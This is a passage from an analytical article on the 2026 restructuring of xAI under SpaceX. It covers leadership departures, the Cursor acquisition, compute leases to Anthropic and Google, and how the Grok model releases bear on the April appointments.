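The joke also concerned a much more important decision, which was to rent SpaceX's computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic, Claude's developer, was therefore using chips that might otherwise have trained Grok. The Decoder described the arrangement as supposedly temporary. It may have made financial sense, particularly if the AI group was using its chips badly. But the decision belonged to SpaceX's leadership, and it limited what any head of pre-training or post-training could do.

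The April structure also kept changing. Pasini lost the human-data team in June, and in November The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that the group had laid off about 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team. Training runs are hard to plan when the organisation keeps changing, even if it can be sensible to drop a product that isn't working. xAI staff had already complained in March that the upheaval was damaging morale and holding the company back.

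By Musk's own account, the group did not quickly catch up with its rivals. Electrek reported in July that he still conceded Grok was not as good as competing models and was recommending it partly because it cost less to run. In August he told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. These remarks make it hard to credit the structure with a recovery, but they don't prove it was wrong, because four months is a short time to rebuild a laboratory.

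The sceptical reading fits the evidence better, although Nicolls's changes were more than cosmetic. Giving pre-training and post-training separate owners was a sensible improvement. But there is no sign that Chaplot, Madaan or Gupta could keep chips that Musk wanted for something else, delay a release or hire the people they needed. Without that authority, they were responsible for results they did not sufficiently control.

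### Tesla as a precedent

Business Insider wrote that Musk was using "the Tesla playbook" at xAI. His comparison is easy to understand if he meant Tesla's early years. Tesla changed chief executive three times between August 2007 and October 2008, when Musk took the job, and it had to replace the gearbox of its first car, the Roadster. It later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. This supports the modest claim that a company can lose its early leaders, redo important work and still succeed.

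Tesla's example doesn't show that the upheaval caused its success, or that upheaval usually leads to success. People remember Tesla because it survived, but many other companies that lost their founders and started again failed.

The evidence from later episodes at Tesla is mixed. The Next Web wrote that the company was months from insolvency when it launched the Model 3. CleanTechnica's *Total Mess at Elon Musk’s xAI, “Not Built Right” and “Being Rebuilt”* (2026), a very critical opinion piece, credits the Tesla executive Jerome Guillen and his team, who assembled cars under a tent, with rescuing production at the last minute. If that is right, the Model 3 is a better argument for giving a capable person a clear job and enough staff to do it than for Musk managing everything himself.

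Tesla's self-driving software is probably a closer match for xAI, because it also depends on training neural networks. CleanTechnica says that Tesla decided its approach was wrong and rewrote the system almost from scratch at least twice, and that its robotaxis are nearly a decade behind plan. They were supposed to cover about half of the US population by the end of 2025. Some of the rewrites may have been necessary, since engineers often discover a method's limits only after trying it, but starting again did not make the remaining work predictable.

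Tesla knew how many Model 3s it had to build each week, and that number did not depend on other carmakers' progress. xAI was trying to match Claude while Anthropic was improving it, so every month spent reorganising left xAI with more to catch up on.

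## What became of the three appointments?

Chaplot reportedly left xAI within about a month of Nicolls's memo. There seem to be no public reports of what happened to Madaan or Gupta after April, so it is uncertain whether they still work there. The company also changed so much over the following months that the three jobs, as Nicolls described them, may not have lasted long after Chaplot left.

### Chaplot's departure

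Chaplot had reportedly left by early May, less than two months after announcing he was joining. His last day doesn't appear to be public, but he could have led pre-training under Nicolls for about four weeks at most.

Neither Chaplot nor xAI seems to have given a reason for his departure, and he may have resigned or been dismissed. Staff from Cursor had been visiting xAI's offices that spring to discuss employees' work, and The Information reported that more exits followed, including job cuts. If Chaplot resigned, his reasons could have included the chips' poor performance or SpaceX's recent option to buy a company that might do some of the same work, but this is speculation.

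A new pre-training lead could do something useful in a month, such as stopping a bad experiment or changing the data for the next model, but he could hardly have planned and finished a large model in that time.

Chaplot's next known role was as an adviser to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that builds models for Indian languages. Majumdar (2026), in *Former xAI Engineer Devendra Singh Chaplot Joins Sarvam AI as Adviser*, reported the appointment at the end of July. Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot* (2026) described the hire as strengthening the research team but gave no job title. An adviser may work only a few hours a month and have a full-time job elsewhere, so this may not be his main work. Entrepreneur India described xAI as the last place he had worked, which suggests that he had not announced another job by then.

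Sarvam works on a much smaller scale than xAI. It had recently raised $234 million, and its co-founder Pratyush Kumar said it had trained three models with about $20 million of computing power. A company with that budget cannot afford many failed training runs, so someone who has worked on large ones could be valuable to it.

### Who led pre-training next?

Chaplot was at least the second head of pre-training to leave in about two months, after Manuel Kroiss or Guodong Zhang. Such turnover is disruptive because a departing lead takes away knowledge of which experiments failed and why the team chose its current plan.

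The team was also very small by June, when The Decoder repeated a report that it had fewer than five people. The paper on Mistral 7B, a far smaller model, had 18 authors. The comparison is inexact, because not all 18 worked on pre-training and xAI had other staff looking after its data and chips. But with so few people, one resignation could stop a whole line of work.

The Decoder did not name a new lead, and it is unclear who runs pre-training as of December 2026. Cursor's staff probably do part of the work, since Cursor has said it trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI.

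### Madaan and Gupta

Kanchwala's profile of 9 April is one of the last articles to report Madaan and Gupta in their new jobs. The lack of later news is only a slight reason to think they stayed, because dozens of people left xAI that spring and the press named few of them. Chaplot was also better known than Madaan or Gupta because of his time at Mistral, so reporters were more likely to notice when he left.

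Madaan probably lost colleagues, whether or not he stayed. Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (29 May 2026) reported departures from the teams working on coding, voice features and the infrastructure for building new models. The infrastructure team's work was close to his April job, and his February job had included voice.

A report that xAI's "head of post-training" had left would not necessarily refer to Gupta, because Beibin Li led post-training for Grok Code and xAI was still deciding on job titles in April. The four Grok Code leaders who left within months held jobs closer to Li's than to Gupta's.

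If Gupta was still at xAI in June, he had to work with a new head of human data. Bloomberg described the outgoing head, Diego Pasini, as a "college-aged engineer" who had been at xAI for a year and a half. His replacement, Jack Garabedian, had been at SpaceX since 2021. Garabedian may well have been better at managing hundreds of people, but he came from satellite internet and would have needed time to learn what makes a good training example. Gupta's team would have noticed any change in data quality fairly quickly.

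### More than 50 departures

The Information counted the loss of more than 50 researchers and engineers, some of whom went to Meta or to Thinking Machines Lab, the company Chaplot had left to join xAI.

The total overstates the damage because it includes people xAI laid off or fired. Musk had sent auditors to find weak staff, so he presumably saw some of those exits as progress. The moves to Meta and Thinking Machines are more worrying for xAI, since other laboratories evidently wanted those people. The count also starts in February, so some of the 50 had left before Nicolls wrote his memo.

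The explanations offered for the exits include hard deadlines, job cuts, better offers from rivals and shares that employees could sell. All of these probably played some part:

- **Deadlines** fit the accounts of constant emergencies that current and former employees gave to Business Insider.
- **Cuts** account directly for some of the exits. They probably caused others too, because people who see colleagues dismissed tend to start looking for another job.
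- **Rival offers** explain where people went better than why they wanted to leave. Good researchers at every leading laboratory get such offers, and many turn them down.
- **Shares** made it easier to leave, but SpaceX did not list until 12 June. Anyone who left in the spring could not yet sell on the stock market, though private companies sometimes arrange sales for their staff.

### The purchase of Cursor

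About two weeks after the memo, SpaceX disclosed that it was working closely with Cursor and might buy it for $60 billion. That was about twice Cursor's valuation of the previous November, and nearly a quarter of the $250 billion SpaceX had paid for xAI. In *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*, Peers asked what SpaceX's shareholders had got for that $250 billion. He thought the main reason to buy Cursor was that xAI could not catch up by itself.

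Companies rarely negotiate a deal of this size in two weeks, so the talks had probably begun before Nicolls announced his new structure. If so, SpaceX was never relying only on the April leaders to fix Grok's coding. It had hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor in March, so it already knew something about how Cursor worked.

Cursor had paying customers and extensive information about how programmers use AI. No training team could have produced either in a few months, so the purchase wasn't necessarily a judgement on Chaplot, Gupta or Li. But the $60 billion price suggests that the buyer didn't expect its own engineers to solve the problem soon.

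SpaceX announced in June that it would go ahead with buying Cursor, and it completed the purchase on or around 15 August, according to Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’*. Cursor's employees then moved to SpaceXAI's Slack. Gizmodo, citing The Information, wrote that 45 of them had left since April, although Cursor was hiring quickly and its total staff had grown.

It must also have changed the jobs Nicolls had assigned. Cursor had its own people training coding models and building tools, and someone had to decide how their work would fit with Li's, Gupta's and Madaan's. SpaceX does not seem to have published a new list of team leaders.

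### Renting chips to rivals

Chaplot left at about the same time as news broke that SpaceX would rent a data centre to Anthropic. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), a blog post of 7 May, quotes Musk as saying he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because the company had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. Musk also reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison observed that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, which made the arrangement risky for Anthropic.

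If training had already moved, the first lease took little away from the main Grok runs. It did remove chips that researchers could have used for experiments, and the business soon grew. The fullest account is IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report of 23 November:

- Anthropic and SpaceX signed or amended several agreements between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion and lasting until 2029.
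- Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which SpaceX is due to finish delivering in December 2026.
- Google is renting about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029.

The $120.5 billion is a maximum, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in January and March 2027. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) puts the Google figure at about $800 million a month, but the higher figure comes from SpaceX's own filings and is more likely to be right.

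At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would spend the $20 million that Sarvam needed for three models in less than five hours.

Google's price works out at about $8,400 per chip per month. If SpaceX could rent out similar chips at that price, using 50,000 of them for a two-month pre-training run would cost it about $840 million in lost income, not counting staff pay. In April, Chaplot would have competed for chips mainly with other teams at xAI, but by the autumn whoever had his job was also competing with paying customers.

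xAI and X needed money. Free Malaysia Today reported that, according to SpaceX's listing documents, the two had together lost $6.4 billion from their operations on revenue of $3.2 billion, which means they were spending three dollars for each dollar they earned. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that renting out computing power now provides more than half of SpaceX's revenue. IT之家 attributes that share to the whole AI unit, which also sells Grok, but rentals on this scale must make up most of the unit's revenue. SpaceX also wanted more customers. It held talks with Microsoft over the summer, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, which says that Musk was at first reluctant to enter the business.

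SpaceX has been building more capacity at the same time. Musk has said it added more than a million AI chips, and in November it announced plans to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas. Google's contract is for 110,000 chips, no more than about a tenth of that, so it alone need not leave Grok short. Anthropic's share is probably much larger, given what it pays.

### Did Musk say the company could not compete?

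Internal messages seen by the New York Times show that Musk briefly renamed a chat with hundreds of AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". The Times published its report in late November, and IBTimes UK and other outlets covered it then, but IT之家 dates the renaming to August.

The name is good evidence that Musk was angry, but weaker evidence that he had given up on Grok. According to IT之家, he warned the same engineers that he might fire anyone who wasted chips while the company was behind, and called such waste a betrayal of the team. He also made some of them report each week on why they needed expensive chips. He would have had less reason to do this if he had decided to stop competing.

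Musk was clearer when he told staff that the company trailed Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it would earn more by renting out computing power than by keeping it all for its own products. Faisal adds that Musk thought the money each chip earned mattered more than benchmark scores. By that standard, a training lead could produce a better model that still didn't earn enough to justify the chips it used.

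### The two-month target

Nicolls wanted training performance to improve significantly within two months of his memo, by early June. xAI does not seem to have announced whether it met that goal. In late May, engineers had still not quite finished the new training software Musk was promising, so any improvement by the deadline probably came from smaller fixes to the old system.

Musk's threats in August suggest that he was still unhappy with how people used the chips. They don't prove that Nicolls missed his target, because Musk may have been objecting to chips that ran efficiently on experiments nobody needed.

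### New names, and Claude in Grok Bot

xAI adopted the name SpaceXAI on 6 July, although Musk was already using it in May. On 4 October he agreed to change it again, to SpaceXSI, when a user on X suggested it. The US president, Donald Trump, had ordered federal agencies a few days earlier to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, noted that Musk had set no date, but news reports were using the new name by late November. The new names tell us little about who was doing the work.

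Three days later, Musk announced a more important decision about Grok Bot, an app launched in August that gives each user an AI agent. The agent works on its own computer and can carry out several tasks at once. Musk said the app would use "the best back end model for any given task", including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). He did not say which tasks would go to which model.

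This was probably good for users, who care more about the result than about whose model produced it. It was less welcome to the training teams. Before October, a Grok product had to use a Grok model, even if a rival's was better. Now the product team could replace the Grok model with a competitor's for individual tasks, and SpaceX would pay the competitor.

### The Grok models

The group kept releasing models throughout these changes, with Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 on 12 August. SiliconANGLE reported that engineers had trained Grok 4.6 for longer, using "high-quality engineering data" and an AI-generated dataset meant to improve its reasoning. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using Grok 4.5 to improve the fine-tuning, particularly for science and programming.

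Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks in areas such as science, coding and financial services. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61, and Claude Fable 5 scored 62. Grok beat Fable 5 on three of nine other benchmarks, including AA-Briefcase, which consists of office projects that would take a person weeks.

This was a strong result for a company whose manager had called it "clearly behind" in April. It is also hard to reconcile with Musk's remark to Cursor's staff, days later, that his AI company had fallen behind. He may have been thinking mainly of coding, and a combined index can hide a weakness there. He may also have expected Anthropic and OpenAI to release something better soon, and Anthropic did release Opus 5.5 in September. Or he may have exaggerated the problem to motivate new employees. The decision to put Claude in Grok Bot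 suggests he did believe Grok was worse at some tasks.

Grok 4.7 followed, and Grok 4.8 was still in training in November.

### Why the results don't settle much about the April leaders

The dates make it difficult to judge Chaplot, Madaan and Gupta by these models. Suppose Grok 4.5 needed two months of pre-training and then two months of post-training before its release in July. Pre-training would have begun in March, when Chaplot was just arriving, and ended at about the time he left, so someone else would have chosen most of the data and the design. If the work took longer, he had even less influence on the plan, and if it took less time, his successor may have made the important decisions.

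Grok 4.6 came out a month after Grok 4.5, so work on the two models must have overlapped. Chaplot may have influenced both through an early choice about data, or he may have influenced neither. Grok 4.7's larger base model probably came after his time, and Cursor helped train it.

Gupta's case is even harder to judge, because it isn't known how long he kept his job. If he stayed until August and Grok 4.6 answered questions better than Grok 4.5, he might have produced the gain by improving the rewards. But the longer training run, the new data or Li's work on coding could also have produced it, and a score for the finished model doesn't separate these causes.

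Outsiders could hardly see Madaan's contribution even if he did the job very well. Better tools let researchers run more experiments and lose less time to failures, and they help every model a little. Measuring that would require xAI's internal records of how long runs took and how often they stopped, before and after April.

The same problem applies to blame. If Grok 4.5 was weaker than it should have been, the cause might equally have been a poor decision by one of the three, the loss of experienced staff or the accidental deletion of training data. A pre-training lead can prevent some accidents by insisting on backups, but Chaplot left after less than two months, and it isn't clear whether the deletion happened before, during or after his time there.
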